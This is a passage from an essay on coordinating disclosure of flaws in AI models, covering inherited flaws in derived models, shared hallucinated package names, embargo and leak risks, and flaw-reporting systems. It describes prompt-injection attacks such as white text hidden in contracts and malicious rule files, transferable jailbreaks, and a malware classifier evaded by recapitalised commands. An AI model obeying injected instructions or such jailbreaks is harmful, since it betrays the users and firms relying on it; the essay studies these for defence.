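In the misses that Fetterman examined most closely, the inherited components that normally carry evidence of malice were still active, but later computation reversed their effect. The security training had apparently tied the verdict too closely to the usual spelling of certain commands, which helped on ordinary scripts but failed when the spelling changed. There was no easy remedy. When Fetterman told the model to judge a script by its overall purpose, it caught all the scripts with the abbreviated command, but its misses on one set of 43 recapitalised scripts rose from 5 to 12.

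The numbers are small and most of the misses come from a handful of techniques, so Fetterman treats the misses as counterexamples rather than as an estimate of how often attackers would succeed. The version of Llama in the comparison had also received Meta's own training in following instructions, which makes it closer to a sibling of Foundation-Sec than a parent and may explain some of the difference. Still, a security team that tested only Llama would have found no problem, and no one would have written a notice about a flaw in Llama. Other people can also build products on Foundation-Sec, and those products may inherit a flaw that began with it. A lineage that recorded only the original Llama would not identify them as a group.

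### Flaws that unrelated backbones share

Some flaws occur in models with no known common ancestor. The best-documented case is coding assistants inventing software packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same 40,000 or so programming questions to five models from four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek). Churilov then checked the packages they named against PyPI and npm, the main public package indexes for Python and JavaScript. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of the mentions were of packages that did not exist when the model named them.

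The models invented 2,282 different names, and all five invented the same 104. Earlier versions of the study gave 127, but a new check in November 2026 removed legitimate names. The 104 are less than 5 per cent of the distinct names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42 per cent. An attacker who registered one of them could target users of all five models. So far this seems to be rare. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names were registered, at least one of them with malware.

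Churilov also measured the overlap between each pair of models. If *A* and *B* are the sets of names that two models invented, the measure is

*J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|*

that is, the number of names they share divided by the number of different names they produced together. It is 0 for two models with nothing in common and 1 for two identical sets. The average was 0.219. DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap, at 0.342, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from Anthropic, had one of the lowest, at 0.176. Two models from one company need not share a backbone, so this does not test inheritance directly. But anyone who used the developer's name as a guide to which models make the same mistakes would have done badly here.

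Models from different developers probably produce the same wrong package names because they are trained on the same public tutorials and documentation, some of which refer to a package by an informal name. Models may also extend a naming convention to cases where it doesn't apply. If so, the flaw is inherited from data rather than from a backbone, and no record of model lineage would reveal it. It could also affect far more products than are built on any one model.

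Most invented names still appear in only a few models. Churilov notes that 81 per cent of the distinct names in the study he repeats, which covered models from 2023 and 2024, each came from only one model. How often models share a mistake also depends on its type. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), which examined Rust code, found that 55 per cent of invented modules turned up in more than one model, compared with 25 per cent of other invented items. A coordinator could not tell from an invented name alone whether the fault belonged to one backbone or to the whole field. Trying the same questions on other models would help to settle this.

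PyPI's security team and the security firm Socket were better placed than deployers to act on the universal names. Churilov sent them the list and asked which names an outsider could register. An index that blocks a name protects everyone who might install it, whichever model suggested it, so a registry of products would add little to the fix for this flaw.

Deliberate attacks can cross model families too. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents with 13 backbones and found that malicious instructions prepared with one agent still worked on agents with other backbones.

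### When unrelated models react alike

The overlap may extend to judgement. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios each. In every scenario, an asset's price differed from its true value, and a sensible trader would buy when the price was too low and sell when it was too high. The researchers estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between price and value, and subtracted that response. They then measured how far the remainders rose and fell together for each of the 21 pairs of models.

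Their reason for doing this is that independent errors cancel out in a crowd and shared errors do not. Suppose *N* traders each have a remainder with variance *σ²*, and the average correlation between two traders is *ρ*. The variance of the group's average is then

*(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²*

As the group grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated the second term at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Mixing models could therefore remove only about half of the variance, however many models were used.

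More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The second result is weak evidence because the researchers used no more than two models from any company. At most three of the 21 pairs had a company in common, and a real effect could easily go undetected in so few. As with the invented packages, a shared company is also an imperfect sign of a shared backbone. Ross and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 350 models that attributed much of the models' agreement on wrong answers to shared architectures. The trading study suggests that unrelated models can behave alike, but it doesn't show that ancestry is irrelevant.

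When the models had accurate information, their correlated behaviour helped by moving the simulated price closer to the true value. It became a weakness when the researchers supplied eight pieces of false commentary, all claiming that the asset was worth 25 to 30 per cent less than the displayed estimate. With neutral commentary, every order from the three models tested pushed the price in the right direction. With the false commentary, and with language models doing all the trading, the share of such orders fell to 68 per cent for a Gemini model, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a finder had reported this against one of the Claude models, and a coordinator had then warned only the makers of products built on that model, Google's customers would have been left out. However, the market had a single asset and artificial rules, and the researchers leave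 open whether the same correlations appear in other fields.

### From a list of relatives to a list of tests

A coordinator who looks up every product built on a faulty backbone will find some that don't have the flaw and miss others that do. π0.5 would be listed for a patch that barely affects it, so an advisory that declared every listed product "affected" would raise false alarms. The list would also omit a trading product built on another company's model, even if the same false commentary could mislead it.

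The list is more useful as a set of products to test. If a flaw is clearly connected to one backbone, products that share the relevant part of that backbone are more likely to have the flaw than products chosen at random, and one test can serve for all of them. Pang and colleagues suggest keeping a common collection of test patches for each ancestor, though they have not tried this. A deployer who runs such a test also needs a harmless comparison, such as the noise used in the robot study. Without one, the deployer may blame the backbone for a weakness in its own product. Until the test is done, the product's accurate VEX status is "under investigation".

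Passing a test shows only that a product resists the attack used in that test, since π0.5 withstood adversarial patches from its ancestor but did worse against one from another model family. The coordinator should also try the reported attack on a few unrelated backbones before contacting deployers. This would give an early indication of whether the flaw is limited to one lineage or the warning has to go much further.

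## How deployers can respond, and how long a flaw should stay secret

A warning is useful to a deployer only if the deployer can act on it before an attacker exploits the flaw. The second premise of the argument for a registry is that deployers can do this. Suppose the maker of the legal-research assistant learns that its backbone follows instructions hidden in contracts as white text. The maker has six main options. The table gives rough costs and delays, which vary a good deal between products.

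| Option | Main cost | Delay | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a corrected version | Retesting the product and repeating any fine-tuning or merge | Short for an API call, at least a training run for a modified copy | Variants of the attack that the correction misses |
| Switch backbone | New prompts, new tests and perhaps a new contract | Usually the longest | Flaws that both backbones share, and any that only the new one has |
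| Filter inputs or outputs | Some harmless requests fail, and each request takes longer | Short if the product already has a filter | Attacks in a form the filter does not recognise |
| Remove permissions | Users lose functions | Short | The backbone still obeys the attacker in whatever it may still do |
| Add human review | Staff time for every output | As long as it takes to find and brief reviewers | Errors that a hurried reviewer overlooks |
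| Suspend the product | Everything the product earns or does | Almost none | The flaw itself, and any harm already done |

Every option short of suspending the assistant leaves some of the risk in place. Without permission to send email, it can't pass a client's papers to the other side, but it can still leave the penalty clause out of a summary. A filter that strips white text from the page would miss an instruction hidden in tiny print. A lawyer who reads the whole contract will notice the missing clause, but then she hardly needs the summary. Switching the backbone model may not help much, because other language models also follow injected instructions. Switching is a better remedy for a robot whose weakness comes from one particular image encoder.

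Suspending a product is the most disruptive response, but deployers do resort to it. In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs roughly 70 per cent of websites, leaked before the patches were ready. The EU's computer emergency team, CERT-EU, advised organisations that couldn't patch immediately to consider disconnecting their applications from public networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. ITWeb's *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* reports that government bodies in the Netherlands and Finland took websites offline as a precaution. An organisation could follow CERT-EU's advice without knowing how the flaws worked. In this weak sense the premise is true of almost any deployer, since almost all of them can switch their products off. Whether a deployer can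 reduce the risk with a level of disruption it would accept depends on the less drastic remedies, and those depend on who controls the backbone.

### Hosted models and copies nobody can recall

When a developer corrects a hosted model, every product that calls the current version gets the correction, even if its deployer has not heard of the flaw. A notice is still useful to a deployer that has stayed on an older version, or whose tuned prompts behave differently after the change. It would also lead deployers to check whether anyone had exploited the flaw earlier, but they may never receive one. OpenAI says in its policy on CVE numbers that it will generally not reserve a number for a problem on its own servers, so a deployer that relies on CVE records could remain unaware of the flaw and its correction.

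Central control also makes it possible to withdraw a model from everyone at once. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks, days after the model launched. Deployers that had built on the model could only switch to another or wait.

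A developer of open weights can publish a corrected version, but it cannot change or delete copies that others have downloaded. The PHP Foundation has the same difficulty. Its patches covered versions 8.2 to 8.5, and older versions will get no official fix. At the time, 73 per cent of PHP installations online were running versions that had lost support, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The owners of those servers had to upgrade PHP before they could use the patch. Similarly, a deployer with a fine-tuned copy of an old backbone has to move to the corrected version and then fine-tune it again.

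Warning deployers can protect their customers from injected instructions, but it does almost nothing to prevent the misuse of weights that are already public. The person who hid white text in the contract needs the law firm to run a vulnerable assistant, so the attack fails once the firm's supplier fixes its copy. Someone who wants an open model to explain how to build a weapon can download the old weights and use the jailbreak on his own computer, whatever the deployers do.

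### Removing the flaw or only the example

A fix may block the reported prompt without removing the underlying weakness. Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both work in the field (Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers), but their essay gives no figures for how many variants still get through. They also mention research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks in two of four leading models. These jailbreaks work on many kinds of harmful request. A developer that blocks one class may therefore have many others left to block.

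Some models may have learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak rather than the harmful request it contains. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems for MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They sent each system 264 hazardous requests, first worded plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, and analysed the results for eleven of the techniques. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent for the plain requests to 18.65 per cent for the jailbreaks. However, three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests.

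The three systems may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests. The software that judged the answers may also have made mistakes. Or the systems may have refused because of the jailbreak's form, in which case they would also refuse a harmless question phrased as a familiar jailbreak and might answer a harmful one phrased in a new way. Maple and colleagues did not determine which explanation is right, but they warn that developers can fit a system to known test prompts without making it more robust in general.

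A fix can also move the weakness elsewhere, as happened when Fetterman told the PowerShell classifier to judge scripts by their overall purpose. These examples don't show how often a fix in a commercial product stops variants as well as the reported prompt, but they give deployers a reason to test a fix with attacks that nobody used to develop it.

They also need to run enough tests. To be 95 per cent confident that a jailbreak now works less than once in 200 attempts, a deployer needs about 600 attempts without a single success (0.995⁶⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05), and the result covers only the wording it tested.

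### Secrecy as a race

An embargo is meant to give deployers time to finish this work before attackers learn of the flaw. Secrecy helps only while deployers act faster than attackers rediscover the flaw. Suppose an attacker has the same chance of finding it on any day and would take 180 days on average. He then has a 39 per cent chance of finding it during a 90-day embargo and a 15 per cent chance during a 30-day one. If better tools cut his average to 20 days, the chances rise to 99 and 78 per cent.

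Keeping a flaw secret can still help after one attacker has found it, because publication would reveal it to all the others. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says that attackers once took a month or two to turn a public demonstration into part of a toolkit and now take hours or days, according to UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a PHP vulnerability*. AI therefore makes it riskier both to keep a flaw secret for long and to publish it before deployers have prepared.

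The people who receive an early warning are another risk. If each of *n* recipients leaks with probability *q*, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

We assume that *q* is 0.1 per cent over 30 days, which makes each recipient very reliable, and that the risk continues at the same rate if the embargo is longer.

| Recipients | Chance of a leak in 30 days | Chance of a leak in 90 days |
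|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 6% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% |

A coordinator could warn twenty large deployers in confidence with little risk, but if it warned a thousand, the secret would probably get out. To keep the chance of a leak below 10 per cent, each of the thousand would have to be about a tenth as likely to leak it.

The formula counts only the people the coordinator told. A self-employed consultant helped to start the PHP leak by posting about the flaws on the forum Hacker News. He later apologised and said he hadn't known about the embargo because his contact had told him there wasn't one, as her own contact had told her, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. If each of 100 recipients tells two other people, 300 people know the secret, and the chance of a leak in 30 days rises from 10 to 26 per cent, even if the newcomers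 are as careful as everyone else. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol to label confidential messages with who may share them and with whom, but the protocol isn't legally binding, as the network company Akamai points out in *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*.

### How the PHP embargo broke

Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the PHP Foundation's account of the last day. The maintainers had planned to release the patches at 14:00 UTC on 22 October. At about 15:00 on 20 October, the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online, without technical details but with false information about the release time and severity. The maintainers published an advance notice that evening and moved the release a day earlier. Calif, the security firm that had reported one of the flaws, accidentally published a video of a working attack half an hour after the notice. It removed the video,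 but copies had already spread.

Early the next morning Chainguard, which supplies ready-built software, released versions containing the fix more than six hours before the agreed time. It had received the patch early so it could prepare. Its chief executive defended the decision and said he had consulted several researchers first. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while most users still couldn't install it.

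Filters can reveal a flaw in the same way. Fastly runs a network that delivers and protects websites. Its *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship*, which criticises another vendor's conduct, explains that attackers can send requests through such a network, see which ones a new rule blocks, and work out what the rule is for. A deployer that adds a filter to a public chatbot during an embargo runs the same risk. Removing a permission from the product would reveal less about the attack, and human review might be invisible from outside.

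The embargo had some value. Calif's researcher found the exploitable flaw on 11 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), ten weeks before the public leak, and the leak brought the release forward by only one day. But at least one attacker may have known earlier. Amazon says its threat-research system detected attempts to exploit the flaws before their public announcement, according to DonanımHaber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekâsı, PHP'deki kritik açığın bulunmasına yardımcı oldu*. It is unclear whether those attackers used leaked information or found the flaws themselves.

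### Early notice in stages

OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped Calif to find the PHP flaw, responded with a five-stage plan for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, build a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations get a head start, for instance to adapt the fix to an older release or prepare a filter.
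3. The group brings in government agencies.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plans have settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and continues to help operators install the patch.

The maintainers make the final decision about which organisations to tell early, based on how far each can protect others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each participant receives only the details it needs for its job. The group would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked, if attackers began to use it, if a public patch revealed it, or if slow repairs were raising the risk to users.

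Telling organisations in stages reduces the chance of a leak. Under the leak formula, with the same figures as before, that chance is 86 per cent if 1,000 organisations know about the flaw for 60 days. It falls to about 10 per cent if 20 know for 60 days and another 1,000 know for only the last two. A leak in those last two days also does less harm, because the fix is nearly ready.

If applied to a backbone, the criteria would favour makers of widely used filters and companies that host the model for many customers. A small firm with its own fine-tuned copy would score badly on the first criterion because it protects few people, but well on the second because it may need weeks to retrain. OpenAI's plan leaves open how to weigh the two criteria, and the company has asked for advice on balancing wide early notice against the risk of leaks.

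A notice without details is one way to reach such firms. *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (PHP Foundation, 2026) allows a project to announce the date of an upcoming security release, but not the component, symptom or versions involved. A backbone developer could send a similar notice to a thousand deployers, who could then reserve engineers and computing time for a new round of training. But they could not decide which permission to remove without knowing what the attack does.

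### Shorter deadlines for bugs found by AI

In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, Anthropic shortened the embargo that gives other organisations time to fix bugs it has found in their software. For reports made from 1 January 2027, the limit falls from 90 days to 30 for bugs of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is available, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. The limit for bugs that attackers are already exploiting remains seven days.

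Anthropic gives two reasons for the shorter deadline. AI models can now help write fixes, and when one model finds a bug, someone else's model is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but does not publish a rate. It also admits that it did not publish some serious bugs when its own deadline passed. It had reported them more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Some fixes evidently took longer than even the old deadline allowed.

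Some maintainers would go further. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, that he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any bug found with a language model, and to stop handling such bugs under embargo. Coopersmith (2026) replied by pointing to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used DNS servers who seemed to agree.

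Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, anyone who uses AI to find a bug must treat it as public, because such bugs tend to reach the security team from several researchers at once, often on the same day. The reporter must still keep the reproducer, the input or program that triggers the bug, out of public view and offer it to maintainers privately. For bugs that are still secret, the project will normally delay a finished fix by no more than seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. These limits aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the kernel project counts from when a fix is ready and Anthropic counts from when the maintainer receives the report.

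Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing…*). Part of his complaint is that reporters can't see what others have already sent to a private list, so maintainers spend their time sorting duplicates.

People disagree about how common duplicate reports are. In the same mailing-list thread, Bachmeyer (2026) quotes a researcher who had sent a dozen reports to OpenStack, a project that Stanley helps to protect. The researcher said that nobody there had yet called any of them invalid or a duplicate, and that people were exaggerating the problem. A dozen reports to one project are too few to settle the question, but the kernel team gave only an impression, not a count.

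The PHP case offers evidence for both sides. Researchers at OpenAI and Calif identified the exploitable flaw on the same day, but they were working in the same programme, so this was hardly an independent rediscovery. The security firm Wiz is a better example of one because, according to Zorz, it found and reported both flaws on its own.

### Which of these reasons apply to models

The argument from rediscovery applies best to jailbreaks that combine well-known techniques. If researchers can find dozens of them with public methods, other people can too, and a long embargo on one protects very little. A backdoor could stay secret for much longer, because its trigger may be an arbitrary phrase that nobody would guess. The kernel team's experience is with people searching the same source code with similar tools, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly people rediscover flaws in a model.

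Faster repair is a weaker reason for shortening the embargo on a model than on ordinary software. AI can help rewrite a faulty function, but a developer that corrects a backbone has to train and test it, and deployers who fine-tuned the old version then have to repeat that work. When software is hard to update or a flaw requires a change to a technical standard, Anthropic agrees a timetable with the vendor instead of applying its usual deadline. A backbone with hundreds of derivatives is more like these cases than like an ordinary library. A hosted model is closer to ordinary software, and its developer could reasonably accept a short deadline.

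Stanley also worried that a maintainer who discusses a secret bug with a chatbot could help someone else find it, because companies that run language models may train on what users type. This risk is more serious for models than for code, because the text of a jailbreak is the attack itself. A coordinator who tries a jailbreak on several unrelated backbones, to see how far the flaw extends, has to send it to every company that hosts one of them. Running open-weight models privately avoids this, but leaves out the hosted models that many products use.

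Leaks may also do more damage with AI models. The first PHP leak contained only CVE numbers and rumours, so attackers still had to work out the flaws, whereas a jailbreak can be a few lines of text that anyone can copy and use.

Deployers would never learn of a flaw that was kept secret permanently, though this would avoid the timing problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic use non-disclosure agreements in their bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks, and that Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer a limited embargo in which a third party notifies all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. Their proposal focuses on developers, so someone would still have to decide when to tell deployers.

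### What to publish when the weakness remains

An embargo normally ends with publication of the details, on the assumption that most users will soon have the patch. That assumption fails for open weights, because old copies will still work years later. Maple and colleagues set out a policy for MLCommons that takes this into account. Before releasing a result, they consider how severe the weakness is, whether attacks transfer to other models, how easily attackers could repeat them at scale, whether anyone can patch it and what the consequences might be. They treat every publication as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm rather than the most likely one.

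Under this policy, MLCommons can publish overall results, system versions, broad categories of attack, scoring methods and examples with the dangerous parts removed. It withholds exact prompts, reusable templates, code and procedures for turning a plain request into a jailbreak. Developers learn in general terms how the system failed and which safety property the failure affected. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions, so outsiders don't have to take the published claims on trust.

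How much detail to publish also depends on the subject. For weapons capable of mass harm, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the systems in a benchmark, because specialised knowledge is one of the main obstacles for an attacker. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish results for each system in future, because child-safety experts said these would be useful to organisations working against such abuse. It has not done so yet because its automated judge still makes too many errors and 24 requests per category are too few for a reliable margin of error.

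MLCommons wrote this policy for a benchmark that compares many systems, and an advisory about a single flaw has a different purpose. A deployer that knows only the general type of attack can remove a permission or add human review, but it cannot check whether its own product has inherited the flaw. To check, it needs the prompt or the patch, or someone who will run the test for it. A possible compromise, based on the kernel's rule on reproducers, is to describe the flaw in a public advisory and have the coordinator supply the test privately on request. The coordinator would then have to verify that whoever asks runs a product built on the backbone.

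## How reports about AI flaws travel today

A deployer has to learn that a flaw exists before it can ask a coordinator for a test. The third premise of the argument for a registry is that notice cannot reach deployers whom neither the finder nor the backbone developer can identify. Identifying which deployers are in that position requires following a report from the finder to the developer, and then from the developer to the companies that built on the model. Most of the recent work on reporting AI flaws concerns the first step.

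### Where to send a report

Suppose a researcher discovers that a legal-research assistant obeys white text hidden in a contract, and that the same trick works on chatbots from three other companies. She has to decide whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues say that AI researchers who found flaws in several developers' models have come to them with this question. The answer was often to file a separate report with each company, each on a different form. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had channels for such reports, and even more had not heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Some people who find jailbreaks post them on social media instead.

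The researcher may also worry that a developer will sue her. The developer's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a broad reading of either phrase would cover much ordinary testing.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise a proposal they made with 32 co-authors in March 2025. Finders would fill in a standard report with the system, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, the policy it violates and tags to help the recipient set priorities. For a flaw in a model's outputs, the finder should also state how often the bad output appears. An engineer who tries a jailbreak five times without success would then know that it works only one time in twenty.

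Developers would promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless they had evidence that she had broken their published testing rules. They would also accept anonymous reports and let the reporter stay in contact while they reproduced and fixed the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address, which is poorly suited to anonymous reporting or continued contact.

The proposal also includes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive the standard reports and send each one to the organisations that could act on it, including data providers, system developers and the sites that host models. The finder would no longer have to spend a day filling in forms. But Longpre and Appel acknowledge that companies often build models into products without telling the public in advance, which makes it hard to list everyone who might benefit from a report. The center could forward a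 report only to organisations it knew about, so it would still need a way to find the deployers.

In 2024, hundreds of people at DEF CON, a hacker conference, tried a smaller version of structured reporting, using the process that Cattell and colleagues had proposed. The trial showed that finders can write statistically sound reports and that an independent panel can judge them. It did not test whether anyone could find the deployers, because the organisers chose which systems the reports covered.

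### Twelve systems, most of them separate

Longpre and colleagues compared twelve existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The table includes HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes; MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI; and 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI. The OECD's entry is a framework that some governments use internally rather than a public form.

| Reporting system | Accepts reports about | Number of fields | Process for sharing reports |
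|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own systems | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty form | Its own systems | 10–12 | Yes |
| OpenAI's security form | Its own systems | 7 | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | Its own systems | 12–15 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any system | 28–45 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | 53 | Yes |
| 0DIN | Any system | 10 | Yes |
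| OECD framework | Any system | 29 | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Any system | 13–19 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any system | 19 | No |
| AIAAIC, an incident repository | Any system | 10 | No |

Eight of the twelve have a process for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues counted stated processes and policies, not reports that anyone had passed on. Three of the eight belong to AI developers, and the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A developer has a commercial reason to keep quiet about its own flaws and little to gain from helping a rival fix the same ones.

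The forms also leave out information that would help warn deployers. Most collect only the model's name or leave further details to a free-text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or somebody else's product. If the researcher who saw the white-text injection names only the backbone in her report, the developer does not learn about the legal-research assistant, the one product in which she has seen the flaw.

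Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms record whether the finder has already published the flaw or plans to do so soon. Recipients and coordinators consider this critical when deciding which reports to handle first, because no one can warn deployers under embargo once the flaw is public.

### One report for several recipients

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, addresses many of these problems. They designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers and four for coordination bodies. The rest came from incident databases, safety groups, bounty platforms and policy organisations. Companies that build products on other people's models had no separate category, although some of the developers consulted also do this.

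The consultation exposed a conflict between finders, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted a detailed one. FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both by showing only the questions that apply to the case:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Such material can be illegal even to possess, so FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report.
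2. She completes six required fields and as many of the relevant optional ones as she can, up to about 30 in all.
3. She names the affected systems, and the software suggests recipients accordingly: the models' developers, coordinators and incident databases. She chooses which of them to include.
4. The software turns her answers into a machine-readable report. She can download it and send it herself, or have the software deliver it to the recipients she chose.

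By default, FLARE-AI does not keep copies of reports on its servers. This avoids creating a store of unpatched flaws that attackers could steal, and it lets the reporter decide who learns of the flaw.

If the researcher enters the assistant's backbone and the three other models, the software can suggest all four developers, because the developer of a well-known model is public knowledge. It would not suggest the makers of other products built on those models, because nothing in the report identifies them. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning, API dependencies or shared training data to future work. FLARE-AI therefore improves how reports get from finders to developers, and may reach several developers at once, but it was not designed to find deployers.

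FLARE-AI was also still a working demo at its release on 1 July 2026, according to Zhu and colleagues. Anyone could complete a report and download it, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, and the developers were still building the other connections. FLARE-AI named the other organisations that should receive the report, but the reporter had to send it to them herself. Security researchers had tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before, and their comments led to clearer wording and better answer options. Nobody had yet measured whether the system produces more reports or faster fixes.

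Easier reporting may also bring more bad reports. Apple now limits how many bug reports a researcher can submit because it received so many poor ones written by AI, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. The limit kept Bynario, an Italian start-up, from reporting a flaw that could give attackers full control of a Mac, although Apple later contacted the company. A system that sends each report to a dozen recipients would also multiply the time wasted on worthless ones. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* says that specialists expect FLARE-AI to struggle to filter out irrelevant reports and to win support from bodies with enough authority to confirm the rest. Security researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues said that many reports may describe the same flaw with slightly different prompts, so software that looks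 for exact copies will not recognise them as duplicates.

### What a coordinator adds

FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform for handling vulnerability cases, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Specialists from CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team review incoming reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. An integrator is a company that builds somebody else's component into its own product, so most deployers are integrators.

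Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that houses CERT/CC, says that reporting a flaw to one vendor isn't enough. Someone who notices a problem in one model does not check whether other vendors and integrators have the same structural weakness, she says. A coordinator can check by trying the same attack on several underlying models.

A public vulnerability note can inform only those who read it and realise that it applies to them, and some AI flaws never get a CVE identifier. McIlvenny is therefore too optimistic in saying that identifiers and notes can make sure all affected vendors, integrators and users know about a flaw. To warn an integrator before publication, CERT/CC has to know that the integrator exists. Its specialists can find integrators by testing well-known products or asking the developer who its customers are, but neither method will find every small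 firm with a fine-tuned copy of the model.

Independent evaluators also tend to focus on warning the developer. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, aims to give developers advance notice of serious flaws when this is likely to reduce harm. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves the label "security vulnerability" for reproducible problems that people widely agree are undesirable, that could soon help a malicious person do real harm, and that have a specific and feasible technical fix. It puts most problems with model behaviour in a separate category. Requiring that a fix be feasible makes sense for developers, who need time to prepare it, but it is a poor test of whether to warn deployers, who can often limit the damage without a fix.

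Other channels are appearing. El Destape mentions a US bill that would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write standards for flaw reports and maintain a central database. *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* (Antipov, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation platform for exchanging reports of AI incidents and near misses. Deployers could learn from both, but a coordinator cannot tell from a database of flaws or incidents which other products are at risk.

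### What the developer knows about its users

Once the backbone's developer has confirmed the flaw, it may want to warn the companies that use the model. The number of companies it can reach depends on how they obtained the model. The table gives typical cases, though a contract or licence may require more information.

| How the deployer obtained the backbone | What the developer can usually see | Who can contact the deployer |
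|---|---|---|
| Its own API account with the developer | A contact address and the model versions the account calls | The developer |
| An account with a cloud company that resells access | The cloud company, and perhaps its total use | The cloud company |
| A service from another firm that calls the model | The other firm's account | The other firm |
| Weights from the developer's own page | A download, often without a name | The hosting site, if the deployer logged in |
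| A converted copy that someone else published | At most, a public count of downloads | The hosting site, if the deployer logged in |

The developer can most easily warn its direct API customers. It can look up every account that has called the affected version in the past month and write to all of them the same day. The message may still not reach the right person, because the address on the account may belong to whoever pays the invoices. The developer also may not know what each account is used for, which makes it hard to decide whom to warn first.

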